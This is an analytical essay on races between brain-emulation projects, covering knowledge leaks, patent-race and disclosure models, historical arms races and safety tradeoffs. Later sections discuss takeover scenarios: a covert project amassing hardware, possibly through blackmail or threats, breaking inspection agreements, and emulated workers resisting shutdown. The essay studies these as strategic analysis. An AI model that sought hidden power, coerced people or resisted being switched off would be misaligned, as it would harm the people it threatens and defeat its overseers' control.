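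Eckersley and Sandberg also ask whether property rights in computing time would be enforceable. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processors are easy to steal. How much a thief gains depends on when emulation arrives. In the earlier example, a machine able to run one emulation costs $1 billion with no wait for other technology and $31,000 after a thirty-year wait. An intruder could hardly take over a billion-dollar computer unnoticed, but might take over a thousand ordinary servers and run a thousand emulated workers. This supports their view that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers were slower.

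They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them. Many scans would then be ready when the first emulation ran, so the initial population would be larger. Competing projects could have a wider choice of people to emulate from the start, and owning the first good scan could be less of an advantage.

The two authors tentatively favour open science and open-source software, and point to some arguments that computers can be secured. Eckersley, a computer scientist, was more guarded about what people actually build. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), he said it was technically feasible to build computers that encrypt everything at every level, but that nobody did so in practice because they are less convenient. Cloud companies encrypted data on its way to their servers but processed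 it unencrypted. Chip makers have since started to sell processors that keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, but researchers with physical access to such machines have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, so a project that rented someone else's servers would run a real risk of leaks.

### How fast knowledge has spread in other industries

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to study how quickly industrial information leaks. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They knew the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. A private emulation project might therefore hope to keep a typical saving to itself for a year, or less if many of its employees changed jobs.

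A rival that knows how a product works still needs time and money to copy it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) examined 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. If those ratios held for a whole emulation programme, a rival that started from nothing after the leader had spent ten years would need about seven more. Hanson's one-year lead therefore depends on rivals having already done most of the work when the first project succeeds.

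The ratios are probably a reasonable guide to scanning, where a latecomer has to buy equipment and build a plant. They would be much too high for a software change that a rival could copy from a stolen file.

Patents seem unlikely to slow imitators much. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed about 650 research managers on how their firms protected new technology. In most industries, the managers rated patents less highly than being first and moving quickly down the learning curve. In electronics, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner found that patents raised the cost of imitation by only about 7%. A patent also requires its owner to publish the invention. Shulman thought that rights in an emulation design would be insecure, and that the first project would do better to keep the design secret and improve it.

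The memory chip industry may be the closest parallel to the race to reduce the running costs of emulations. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on firms that made seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. A firm's costs fell by about 20% each time its accumulated experience doubled. It learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one, and it learned as much from foreign firms' production as from domestic firms'.

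If research into emulations spread at the same rate, a third of each project's work would in effect reach its rivals, even without theft. If the leader had done 750 researcher-years of work and a rival 100, the leader would have useful knowledge equivalent to about 783 researcher-years and the rival 350. The ratio between them would fall from 7.5 to 2.2.

The rate could be lower for emulations. A competitor can buy a memory chip and examine it under a microscope, but a customer who rents an emulation never receives the software. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. If the leader replaced its whole neuron model, a rival that had spent a year learning the techniques behind the old one might have to start again.

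Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen studied the wider economy in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001. Research by one firm can help others that work on similar technology and hurt others that sell to the same customers. To separate the two effects, they used patents to identify firms with similar technology, and sales to identify competitors. They estimated that research returned about 55% to society and 21% to the firm that paid for it. Emulation projects would be close in both technology and products, so the leader's discoveries could help its rivals a good deal while its sales took away their customers. The economy-wide estimates don't show how long that help takes to arrive.

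*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* estimates how quickly knowledge spreads from the time it most often takes one group to cite another's work. Science took about three years to pass between universities, or between universities and firms, and 3.3 years to pass between firms. Technology took 4.8 years to pass between the same firms. These lags are longer than the ones Mansfield found, partly because researchers have to use an idea and publish their own results before they can cite it. The estimates suit brain emulation at present, because most of the work is academic. For a secret government project, the history of the atomic bomb is a more useful guide than any of the industrial figures.

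### When to announce a success

A project can also choose what to reveal. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms that must solve a research problem before they can develop a product. Neither firm knows whether the problem can be solved. Each pays to keep working on it and can quit at any time. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a first prize, but its rival can then use the solution too, and the two compete on equal terms for a second prize. The firm can instead keep the solution secret and work on the product alone.

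In equilibrium a firm discloses an early success, conceals a later one, and quits if it has had no success after a long time. The reason is what silence does to the rival's hopes. Let *α* be the probability that each firm initially gives to the first stage being possible, and *H* the rate at which each firm solves it if it is. As long as both would disclose a success, the probability after *t* years of silence is

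αe^(−2Ht) ÷ (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α)

Suppose *α* is 50% and *H* is 0.2 a year, so a firm needs five years on average to solve the problem if it has a solution. After five years without news, each firm thinks there is only a 12% chance that it does. If one firm then finds the solution when its rival is about to give up, it does best to keep quiet and let the rival quit, because announcing would raise the rival's estimate from 12% to 100%.

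Early on, the firm weighs a different risk. If it waits and the rival solves the first stage too, it loses half the first prize. If it waits and finishes the product alone, it gains the half of the second prize that it would otherwise have expected to lose. Disclosure can be worthwhile only if

p₁H > p₂μ

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two prizes and *μ* is the rate at which a firm completes the second stage.

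With the sums in Hanson's scenario, this condition is far from met. Suppose the first working emulation brings $10 billion in prestige and licences, and a cost-effective one brings $1 trillion. With *H* at 0.2, the second stage would have to take more than 500 years on average for disclosure to make sense. A project seeking profit would therefore conceal its first success whenever it came. Miller's pioneers would be an exception because they want fame. Yudkowsky similarly argued that competitors share less when they care mainly about being first.

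In the model, a firm that discloses its solution gives rivals all of it. A real project could let journalists talk to its emulation but keep the method secret. It would then get most of the fame, and rivals would learn only that emulation works. It would probably do this early in the race, when rivals were unlikely to quit anyway. Song and Zhao also find that if the first stage is probably solvable but expensive to research, one firm alone can be more likely to finish than two competing firms, because each competitor gives up too soon for fear of being behind. A government that believed this might prefer a single secret project to an open competition.

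### How open the field is now

Most of today's knowledge is public. Anyone can download wiring maps of the adult fly brain and of a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues published 24 datasets with 2,086 data points alongside their report, and a calculator for the cost of an emulation project. Academic scientists gain credit by publishing first, and many funders require them to share data.

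Practical skill spreads less easily than published results. A company entering the field can't learn from a published map of a fly brain how to slice tissue thinly for months without ruining a section, so it will probably have to hire somebody who has done it.

The openness will probably end before the first human emulation. A cubic millimetre of cortex reveals almost nothing about the person it came from, but a scan complete enough to run an emulation might reveal all their memories, and publishing it would let any stranger run a copy of them. Whoever paid for the scan would also have a commercial reason to keep it private. Rivals could probably use the animal data and the general methods for free, but they would have to buy or steal the human scan, which would matter most.

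### What AI developers could use

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) distinguishes three routes to human-level AI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the principles of the brain, and emulating a whole brain. Besides helping rival emulation projects, a discovery made in emulation research could help developers of brain-inspired AI. Between 2023 and 2026, people worried about the dangers of AI disagreed over whether this second possibility made brain emulation research a mistake.

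The critics argue that an emulation needs many parts, including models of several kinds of cell and of the slow changes that let a brain learn. Some parts are much harder to get right than others, so a project will have partial emulations long before a complete one. AI developers have more money than emulation projects and more experience turning such parts into useful programs. If a project found out how the cortex learns, AI developers could combine the rule with their own methods years before anybody emulated a person. The critics doubt that a large project could keep such a result secret, because staff would change jobs and even knowing that something can be done helps others do it.

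The critics add that common shortcuts in emulation make this leak worse. A project can fill gaps in its biological data by training the model until it performs well, but the trained parts will make the model more capable without necessarily making it more human, and AI developers could copy the method. If a project instead leaves out the brain's slow changes, its model might behave like a person for thirty seconds but be unable to form lasting memories. The critics think such a model would be about as useful as a language model.

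Supporters of brain mapping answer that a wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. It contains much less about how the cortex learns, and thousands of small studies have already examined the circuits that would explain this. Supporters are far more interested in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which they believe produce drives such as compassion. Researchers have been studying the hundreds of distinct circuits in those regions a few at a time, and a complete map could show which to study first. Knowing how human kindness works might then help people build safer AI.

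Both sides accepted in their exchanges that any project close to a complete human emulation would probably have produced dangerous knowledge first. They disagreed about whether mapping alone would do so, and about how much risk of faster AI progress to accept in return for research on making AI safe. The critics concede that AI developers have borrowed little from neuroscience so far, which they attribute to how little neuroscience has achieved. At least one company, Flourish, is now deliberately looking for ideas from neuroscience. Flourish, which has reportedly raised $500 million, employs a neuroscientist who wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

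A spillover to AI developers could hurt an emulation leader more than losing a secret to a direct rival. If AI developers used a leaked learning rule to build an equally good engineer that cost $10,000 a year, half what the leader pays in the earlier example, every rival could hire it, and the leader's staff would cost more than theirs.

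## How rivals catch up or overtake

A rival that gets cost-effective emulations a year after the leader can also use them as cheap researchers. The leader's remaining advantage is then an extra year's work on the design. The rival may catch up, or fall so far behind that it has no hope of doing so.

### Two projects, one year apart

Shulman wrote his growth equation for a single project, and nobody in the 2008 debate applied it to two. The calculations below extend his model.

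In the earlier example, a project has spent 10,000 researcher-years on its design and has enough hardware for 10,000 emulated researchers. If one unit of knowledge is 10,000 researcher-years, the project's stock of knowledge starts at 1 and *hk* is 1 per year. A rival starts from the same point a year later, with the same hardware, and learns nothing from the leader. The table shows the leader's efficiency divided by the rival's.

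| Years after the leader starts | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 1.9 | 1.34 | 2.7 | 1,330 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 2.7 | – |
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.7 | – |

In every column, the rival reaches each level of efficiency exactly one year after the leader. With *a* = 0.5 the leader's extra year matters less over time, because it becomes a smaller part of all the work the leader has done. With *a* = 1 the leader stays 2.7 times as efficient for good. With *a* = 1.5 the formula gives the leader infinite knowledge at year 2, so the last column stops there. At year 1.9, the leader can run 80 million researchers and the rival 60,000.

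A year's lead gives less of an advantage when research is slower. If each project starts with 1,000 researchers instead of 10,000, progress is ten times slower, and with *a* = 1 a year's lead makes the leader only 11% more efficient. Even with *a* = 1.5, the leader is 33% ahead at year 10, though it is eight times as efficient by year 19.

### More hardware, or some of the leader's knowledge

A rival with *m* times as much hardware as the leader covers *m* years of the leader's path each year. It draws level this many years after the leader started:

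m ÷ (m − 1)

A rival with twice the leader's hardware catches up at year 2, one with 50% more at year 3, and one with 10% more at year 11. These dates don't depend on the exponent *a*. But when *a* = 1.5, the formula makes the leader's growth infinite at year 2, so a rival needs more than twice the leader's hardware to overtake before then.

Leaks can be added with one more term. Let *s₁* be the leader's stock of knowledge and *s₂* the rival's, and let *g* be the rate at which the rival picks up whatever the leader knows and it doesn't:

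ds₂/dt = h·e(s₂) + g·(s₁ − s₂)

In the bottom row of the next table, *g* is 0.5, so in a year the rival gains knowledge worth roughly half the gap.

| Rival's position | a = 0.5, year 10 | a = 1, year 10 | a = 1.5, year 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hardware, no leaks | 1.09 | 2.7 | 1,330 |
| Half the hardware, no leaks | 1.8 | 245 | 3,700 |
| Twice the hardware, no leaks | rival 1.7 times ahead | rival 3,000 times ahead | 8 |
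| Same hardware, with leaks | 1.00 | 1.01 | 35 |

With *a* = 1, a difference in hardware soon matters far more than a year's head start, so the leader would want to secure hardware early. Hanson's list of 16 November (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) includes the case of a resource that costs much less to grab and defend than it is worth and gives a further advantage to whoever grabs it first. Long leases on data centres might be such a resource. A leader with income from renting out emulations could sign them before its rivals had anything to sell, although a government backing a rival could probably outbid it or cancel the leases.

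Steady leaks eventually close the gap when *a* is 1 or less. With *a* = 1.5, they narrow it slightly at first, but the leader then grows too fast for them to keep narrowing it. By year 1.9, the rival is only about 12 weeks behind, instead of a year, but the leader is still 35 times as efficient as the rival.

Leaks can also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several AI developers who learn from one another. Each developer has a number comparing the extra research ability an improvement brings with the growing difficulty of the next one. Improvements build on themselves if the number is above one and die away if it is below. Two developers might each score 0.7 alone, but if each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair scores 1.1 and progress feeds on itself. The model is about AI, but emulation projects that used their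 own emulations as researchers would have the same kind of loop. A leader that stopped every leak might slow its rivals and, if it needed their discoveries, itself as well.

### When a small lead makes a rival give up

All of these calculations assume that the rival carries on. The standard analysis of whether it would is *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), which models two firms competing for one patent.

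In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on how long it has been working on it. The prize would repay the research of one firm but not of two. The firm that starts first then drives the other out, even if its lead is only a day. It will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor, and after that it will never quit. The later firm would then lose money by continuing, so it would have to quit. Because it can foresee this, it gives up at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

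Whether a trailing project should stay in the race therefore depends on the size of the prize. If each project had to spend Schons's $100 billion on a wiring map, and only the winner got a prize of $150 billion, two evenly matched projects would each expect to win $75 billion on average, less than they spent, so a project that was a month behind should drop out. With a $1 trillion prize, each would expect $500 billion and both would stay. Hanson's prize of many trillions would also keep the nearest rival in the race.

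Fudenberg and colleagues then split the research into two stages, which lets a firm that is behind overtake the leader. A rival with less experience may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader does. Its chance of finishing the whole project then jumps, and the former leader may be the one to quit.

This model fits Hanson's claim that the first project to produce a high-fidelity emulation might not be the first to sell one. Suppose the first stage is a working emulation, the second is a cost-effective one, and each takes any project five years on average, whatever its experience. If the leader has just finished the first stage, a rival still working on it has an even chance of finishing it before the leader finishes the second. The two would then be level, so the rival has a 25% chance overall of being the first to sell. Each extra stage gives the rival another chance to overtake.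 If reaching a much lower cost is a third stage of the same kind, the rival has a 31% chance of getting there first.

A rival in this position would probably keep trying. Suppose the second stage costs $10 billion a year, the interest rate is 5%, and the winner gets $1 trillion. Under the formulas of Fudenberg and colleagues, a place in the second stage is then worth $760 billion to a project alone there and $422 billion to each project if there are two. The rival should stay in as long as its first-stage research costs less than about $84 billion a year. These figures assume, as Miller did, that projects can raise money on the strength of an expected profit.

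Hanson also expected the order of the projects to change because he thought success would depend on thousands of small production details and on dealings with suppliers, distributors and regulators, as well as on the key insights. A project full of neuroscientists might produce the first emulation and then lose to a rival that knew how to get emulated doctors licensed.

A rival could also overtake the leader by choosing a design that improves faster. Suppose the leader's design improves with *a* = 0.5, and the rival starts a year later on a design with *a* = 1. If both designs start at the same efficiency, with *hk* = 1, the rival overtakes after about seven months of work. A very faithful emulation may be the quickest route to something that can talk, but a poor starting point for cutting costs.

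### What rivals can see of one another

Fudenberg and colleagues also looked at secrecy. In their last model, each firm chooses in each period whether to rest, take one step, or sprint two steps at more than double the cost, and it learns its rival's choice only afterwards. Firms that are level both sprint if the finish is close enough. If one firm is two or more steps behind, it drops out and the leader slows to one step per period. A firm only one step behind may stay in the race, because it can draw level by sprinting while the leader takes a single step.

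Suppose a leader is one step from a $100 billion prize and a rival is one step behind the leader. A single step costs $5 billion and a sprint costs $20 billion. If the rival always gave up, the leader would take the cheaper single step, but then sprinting would be profitable for the rival. Both therefore need to be unpredictable. By the model's equations, the leader takes the single step 40% of the time and the rival gives up 70% of the time, and each sprints otherwise. If each could see the other's progress immediately, the rival would always give up.

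Secrecy hides a leader's methods, but if it makes rivals secretive too, the leader may not know how close they are. Fast emulations make this uncertainty worse. A project whose emulated researchers run at a hundred times human speed does more than eight years of thinking in a month, so month-old news about it could miss several advances.

### How hard level and trailing projects try

According to the review by Song and Zhao, earlier models of two-stage races found that firms increase their research most when they are close together. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, explain why and add the effect of copying. In their model, two firms can be level or one can lead by some number of steps, and a follower has to draw level before it can take the lead.

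Each firm's incentive to do research depends on how much more it would earn after an improvement. When two firms are level, each earns little because competition holds down prices, and each would earn much more by getting ahead. When innovations are very large, a leader already earns nearly everything it can, so it stops doing research. A firm that is behind does less research than one that is level, because catching up only brings it into a price war.

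The next table shows solutions to Aghion and colleagues' equations for this case, using invented profits. A leader earns three times as much as each of two firms that are level, and a follower earns nothing. All times shown are averages.

| Time for a follower to catch up by copying alone | Each level firm takes the lead after | A follower actually catches up after | Share of time the firms are level | Time between new advances |
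|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is impossible | 3.1 years | 5.5 years | 22% | 7.0 years |
| 5 years | 5.2 years | 3.3 years | 44% | 5.9 years |
| 1 year | 16.2 years | 1.0 year | 89% | 9.1 years |

Easier copying always makes a firm that is level with its rivals try less hard to get ahead, because any lead would be shorter. But a little copying speeds up progress overall, because it keeps bringing firms back level, which is when they try hardest. With a great deal of copying, hardly any firm tries to get ahead. If emulation projects leaked as quickly as Hanson expected, rivals would stay close, but each might spend less on cutting costs because the others would soon have the same savings.

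The results are different when each step is small, as Hanson expected most savings to be. A leader then keeps doing research, at about the same rate as a firm that is level with its rival. In this version of the model, a follower can close any gap with a single success, much as a rival could by stealing a finished emulation, and it does more research the further behind it is. The exception is an industry where customers buy only from the cheapest seller. There, a follower does almost no research because it would earn nothing by drawing level.

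If two emulation projects sell copies of equally good programmers, customers may well choose on price, and the project with higher costs has little reason to spend money on catching up. If one has scanned a brilliant surgeon and the other a brilliant lawyer, both have customers and both gain from cutting their costs. A project that chose well whom to scan might therefore survive with higher costs for long enough to overtake its rival.

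These models leave out the leader's cheaper researchers, who could let it do more research than an evenly matched rival even if the leader had less to gain.

### Past races between states

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a table of races between states for strategic technologies, including nuclear weapons, satellites and human spaceflight. In four of the best-known cases, the second country achieved the same thing between four months and four years after the first.

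| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

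The gaps between rivals depend heavily on what counts as success. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. If that counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States. Alan Shepard's flight did not reach orbit, but it put an American in space 23 days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin.

The lead in the space race changed from one milestone to the next, as Hanson expected it would with emulations. The Soviet Union was first to orbit a satellite and a person, and the United States was first to put people on the Moon, in 1969. No other country has put people on the Moon yet, so a table of gaps between first and second place can't include a figure for that milestone.

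The comparison leaves out races that only the leader finished. If the rival finishes a year late in five races and gives up in five others, the average recorded gap is one year, even though nobody matched the leader in half the races. In the theory of Fudenberg and colleagues, the rivals that quit are the ones that had fallen behind, which makes the bias worse. People also tend to remember races between two powers that were both trying hard. Governments keep paying out of fear or for prestige when a company would have stopped, which helps keep the recorded gaps short. The second country's timing is a poor guide to the typical competitor's. China, the third country to put a person in orbit with its own rocket, did so in 2003.

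The historical gaps make a lead of between a few months and a few years seem plausible for an emulation project with a determined state rival. But we can't infer from them how much more capable the leader would be by the end of that lead. Being four years ahead didn't make American weapons research any cheaper, because a bomb, unlike an emulation, can't help design a better one.

### Haste

Close rivals may also be tempted to take risks. In his post, Miller described the competition between the American and Chinese militaries as a possible prisoner's dilemma. Both militaries would prefer everyone to slow down and make sure that emulations were friendly, but each would gain by taking huge chances to win, whatever the other did. He hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try and the Americans could go slowly, but he doubted it because of China's growth rate.

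Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win. He thought that emulations would displace competitors by lowering costs, as most new technology does, and that firms and countries would adopt them because they were profitable. He contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which he said are good only for war. Shulman said he did not think peace was impossible, but he argued that with a winner-take-all technology in sight, an unstable arms race could end safely only through measures such as treaties backed by inspection, which he preferred, or through trust in the leading developer's motives.

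In 2016 Shulman, Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom published a model in which AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and take more risk when their rivals are close. A project with a lead can use that time for safety work. In the earlier example, engineers tested each round of changes to an emulation for six months. A project more than a year ahead can run two such tests and still finish first, but one only a month ahead would lose if it ran one.

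But a laggard can be reckless too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each can use it immediately and risk a disaster that harms both, or wait until it understands the technology better. In the model, the effect of a close race depends on the states' enmity, meaning how bad each would consider the other's victory. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little hope of winning, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls when it catches up.

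This result bears on the disagreement between Hanson and Shulman. A clear leader would make the race safer if countries treated emulations as a commercial product, as Hanson argued. But if they saw defeat as a catastrophe, as Shulman argued, a clear lead could be the most dangerous situation, provided the rival was close enough to gamble. The big American lead that Miller hoped for would help only if it was big enough to make China give up.

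Stafford and colleagues also find that making the technology safer can increase the risk, because states respond by using more dangerous versions sooner. But past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk. A quicker sanity test for emulations might increase the risk if projects used the time saved to try much bolder cuts.

Rivals can push a technology too far even when they only want profit. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two such firms with AI companies in mind. Each firm keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. A more advanced technology earns its owner more and its rival less, but every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

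Two competing firms will eventually stop racing if each can see at once when the other stops, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will have no reason to go on. They stop at the latest when the yearly risk of disaster equals the percentage by which another year's progress would raise the profits of a firm level with its rival, if the rival stood still. If that figure is 10%, and the risk starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year, they would stop by year 10 at the latest, after running a 39% chance of disaster in total. In a fixed market that firms divide according to how advanced they are, a single firm whose rival never got started would stop soon after year 5, but would still have run a 13% chance of disaster. Competition could therefore triple the danger in this example.

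The outcome can be much worse when the firms learn of each other's decisions slowly. If news takes long enough to arrive, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may carry on until disaster is certain. Faster news always helps if each firm is sure that the other is rational, because they then stop soon after the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. If they have some doubt, faster news can backfire at first, because each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and so neither stops.

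Fudenberg and Koh measure delay relative to the speed of the technology. Emulations would speed up research so much that almost any delay would be long by this measure. If an emulation project's researchers ran at a hundred times human speed, they could break an agreement to stop and do eight years' work between monthly inspections, which might be frequent by the standards of a nuclear treaty.

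## What makes a lead last once emulations are in use

A leader whose emulations cost less than engineers can rent them out or keep them working on its own design. In the 2008 posts and comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson expected the leader to start selling early. Shulman expected it to improve in private, and thought it could get too far ahead for any competitor to catch up. Much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about the law, the customers and the chance of keeping a secret.

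### Selling early or improving in private

In Hanson's scenario, the leader enters the market once its emulations cost much less than the wages of some profession that has people available to scan. He accepted that selling might let more knowledge escape, but thought the revenue would be irresistible. This assumes the law still protects property, so that the leader can keep what it earns. He also expected many leaks whatever the leader did. If so, staying out of the market protects very little.

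Shulman assumed that rights in an emulation design would be insecure. If the leader sold the technology, it would lose sole control, and competition would push down prices in markets it could have had to itself. So even a project that cared only about profit would do better to improve the technology before selling it. He added that a chief executive might also hesitate to sell because emulations could upset the economy so badly that the profits became worthless.

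A leader that has only just passed the wage test gives up little by staying out of the market while it does private research. Suppose, with invented figures, that its hardware costs $1.2 billion a year, an emulated engineer costs $120,000 a year to run, and customers pay $150,000. The leader can rent out 10,000 engineers and make $300 million a year. If its research then cuts the running cost to $20,000, it can rent out 60,000 engineers on the same hardware and make $7.8 billion a year, provided that the extra supply doesn't lower the price.

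But waiting uses up the lead. If rivals are a year behind and the savings take three months to find, the leader earns the higher profit for nine months. If the savings take a year to find, rivals enter the market at the same time as the leader.

The months or years that Hanson allowed for regulators and employers to accept emulations weaken his own case for selling early. If a leader has a one-year head start but needs a year to get its emulated doctors licensed, it will have revealed its emulations and earned almost nothing by the time rivals catch up. Shulman's leader avoids this delay by selling only what its emulations produce, such as computer games, whose authors don't need a license and can stay unknown to buyers.

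In practice the two plans could be fairly similar. In both, the leader never hands over the software, since even a leader that rents out emulated lawyers runs them on its own machines. The main difference is that Shulman's plan depends much more on secrecy, whereas everybody knows the rented lawyers exist.

### Where the hardware would come from

A leader that improves in private needs far more computers than it started with. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman described three ways to get them: a government could hand over much of its country's computing capacity, the project could buy hardware with money from anonymous sales, or it could approach rich people who own server farms.

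People spend very roughly $200 billion a year on recorded music and video games. If a hidden project earned 1% of that, it could run 100,000 emulations at $20,000 each, which is more than the 72,000 human researchers at all its rivals in the earlier example. Its spending on rented computers would be too small a share of the world's cloud computing bill to attract attention. But tax inspectors would be more likely to question a company that sold $2 billion worth of games with hardly any staff. The plan also assumes that fast emulations would make games people wanted to buy, which takes design skill as well as speed.

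Approaching owners is riskier. Shulman thought that a project could promise them "the Moon", or use blackmail or threats. If the project contacts 30 people and each has a 3% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 60%. Anyone who turns the project down still knows about it.

A government can provide the most hardware at once, but only from within its own borders. Shulman's most ambitious scenario therefore begins with a state that already controls a large fraction of the world's computers. A project that rents machines in many countries avoids this limit until a host government seizes the machines, possibly with working emulations still on them.

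### When a government takes over

Shulman thought it absurd to expect governments to leave such a firm alone. Cheap emulations would upset the military balance and push wages below what a human needs to live on. They would also become the majority of minds in the country, so a democracy would have to deny them the vote or hand them power. He very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would fail to nationalise the firm, which he thought even less likely than governments letting private citizens own nuclear missiles.

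It is less clear whether presidents would understand in time. In the discussion thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one commenter attributes to Hanson the view that governments are too stupid to notice early emulation technology and see what it would do. Another replies that some agencies exist to spot such technology, and that the real difficulty is getting leaders to listen. The order in which the technologies arrive also matters. A government could not miss an emulation that cost $3 million an hour and made the front pages, but it might well miss one that was cheap from the start and whose owners kept it quiet.

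The US government has both succeeded and failed in attempts to control an industry. In 1946 Congress put the production of nuclear material under a federal commission and ruled out patents on atomic weapons. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do so. In those 55 days, an emulation project that doubled its efficiency every month would have become three and a half times as efficient.

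Government seizure of projects would reduce the number of competitors. If three governments take over nine independent projects and run them as three, the average gap between first and second widens from one year to two and a half, assuming as before that projects finish at random times over a decade. Each government might shorten the gap by pooling what its firms know, but it would also stop its engineers from taking jobs with foreign rivals.

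Winning would also mean something different if the competitors were hostile states rather than firms. A firm can do very well by coming second in a market worth trillions, but a defence ministry may regard a rival's equal success as a threat and see no value in sharing the market. Hanson's list of what separates competitors includes several things that make losing more bearable, such as firms owning shares in one another and authorities stopping any one firm from winning too much, though hostile states have little of either.

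Hanson thought governments would be wrong to see the competition as a war they had to win. He wrote that any big new technology can look like a war to people who expect others to fight one, and that governments have wasted a great deal of money on races they thought their region had to win. He thought they overestimate both the advantage of moving first and the harm of letting others dominate. His argument is a good reason to doubt a minister who says the race is winner-take-all, but a minister who believes it may still nationalise a firm.

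### Groups of copies that act as one

To stay ahead, the owner of the leading project has to keep its emulations loyal and its improvements private. Shulman (2010) argues that superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims, would be good at both.

Software companies rely on patents and copyright to stop people from copying their products without paying. The temptation to pirate emulations would be much greater, because labour makes up far more of a firm's costs than software does. An improved emulation that copied itself freely would also drive down its own wages, leaving little return for whoever paid for the improvement. The members of a superorganism could agree to limit their copying without needing a court to enforce the agreement, but this would not stop an outsider from stealing an emulation's file.

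The second advantage is in training. A superorganism could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses of study, test them all, make the best one the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Only a group whose members accept deletion could run so many failed experiments.

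Suppose that training makes the copies' output vary with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the best of 1,000 copies will be 16% better than the mean, and the best of a million will be 24% better. If the best copy is then copied and trained again, with the same gain each time, ten rounds raise output about 4.5-fold with 1,000 copies and 8.8-fold with a million. A thousand times as many copies gives less than double the result, so a rival with far fewer copies could get much of the benefit. The number of rounds matters more, and ten year-long courses take only five weeks at a hundred times human speed. The example also assumes that the tests measure real skill, and if part of the winner's score is luck, the next generation will improve by less.

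Some of what the leader learns about improving emulations may work only on the person it scanned. A change that sharpens one engineer's memory might impair another's. Shulman argues that the more specific the improvements are, the more a superorganism's advantage accumulates. Such improvements would also weaken Hanson's hope that leaks would keep rivals close, because a rival that learned the method would gain nothing without an emulation of the same engineer. But the leader would have to start again whenever it needed someone with different talents.

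All of this depends on emulations not minding being replaced from a saved state. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one somewhere else. Just over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive, and slightly fewer that you would die. As he acknowledges, the survey didn't ask about deleting one copy while others live on. But a project needs only a few suitable people to emulate, and it can choose them.

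### Hanson's doubts about loyal copies

In 2008 Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate well enough to support a strong cartel. Shulman replied by imagining a server farm that runs millions of copies of Alice, a programmer who specialises in one language. A new language appears, and copies of Bob, who knows it, do the work more cheaply. The owner is about to switch off all the Alices, and most other emulations expect to be switched off soon too. He argued that if the emulations resist, the machines' owners will probably lose their property, and Hanson's peaceful market fails. If owners can make emulations obey even when they face being switched off, a state can make them obey while it takes over the world.

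The dilemma is somewhat weaker than it looks, because a worker may leave quietly when the rent runs out and still refuse to invade another country. Hanson replied that hunters couldn't have imagined how farming life would work, nor farmers industrial life, and that the few groups that adopted the new way of life were so successful that others adopted it too or gave way. This is a fair reason to distrust our intuitions about what emulations would tolerate, but it doesn't explain who would make the Alices leave.

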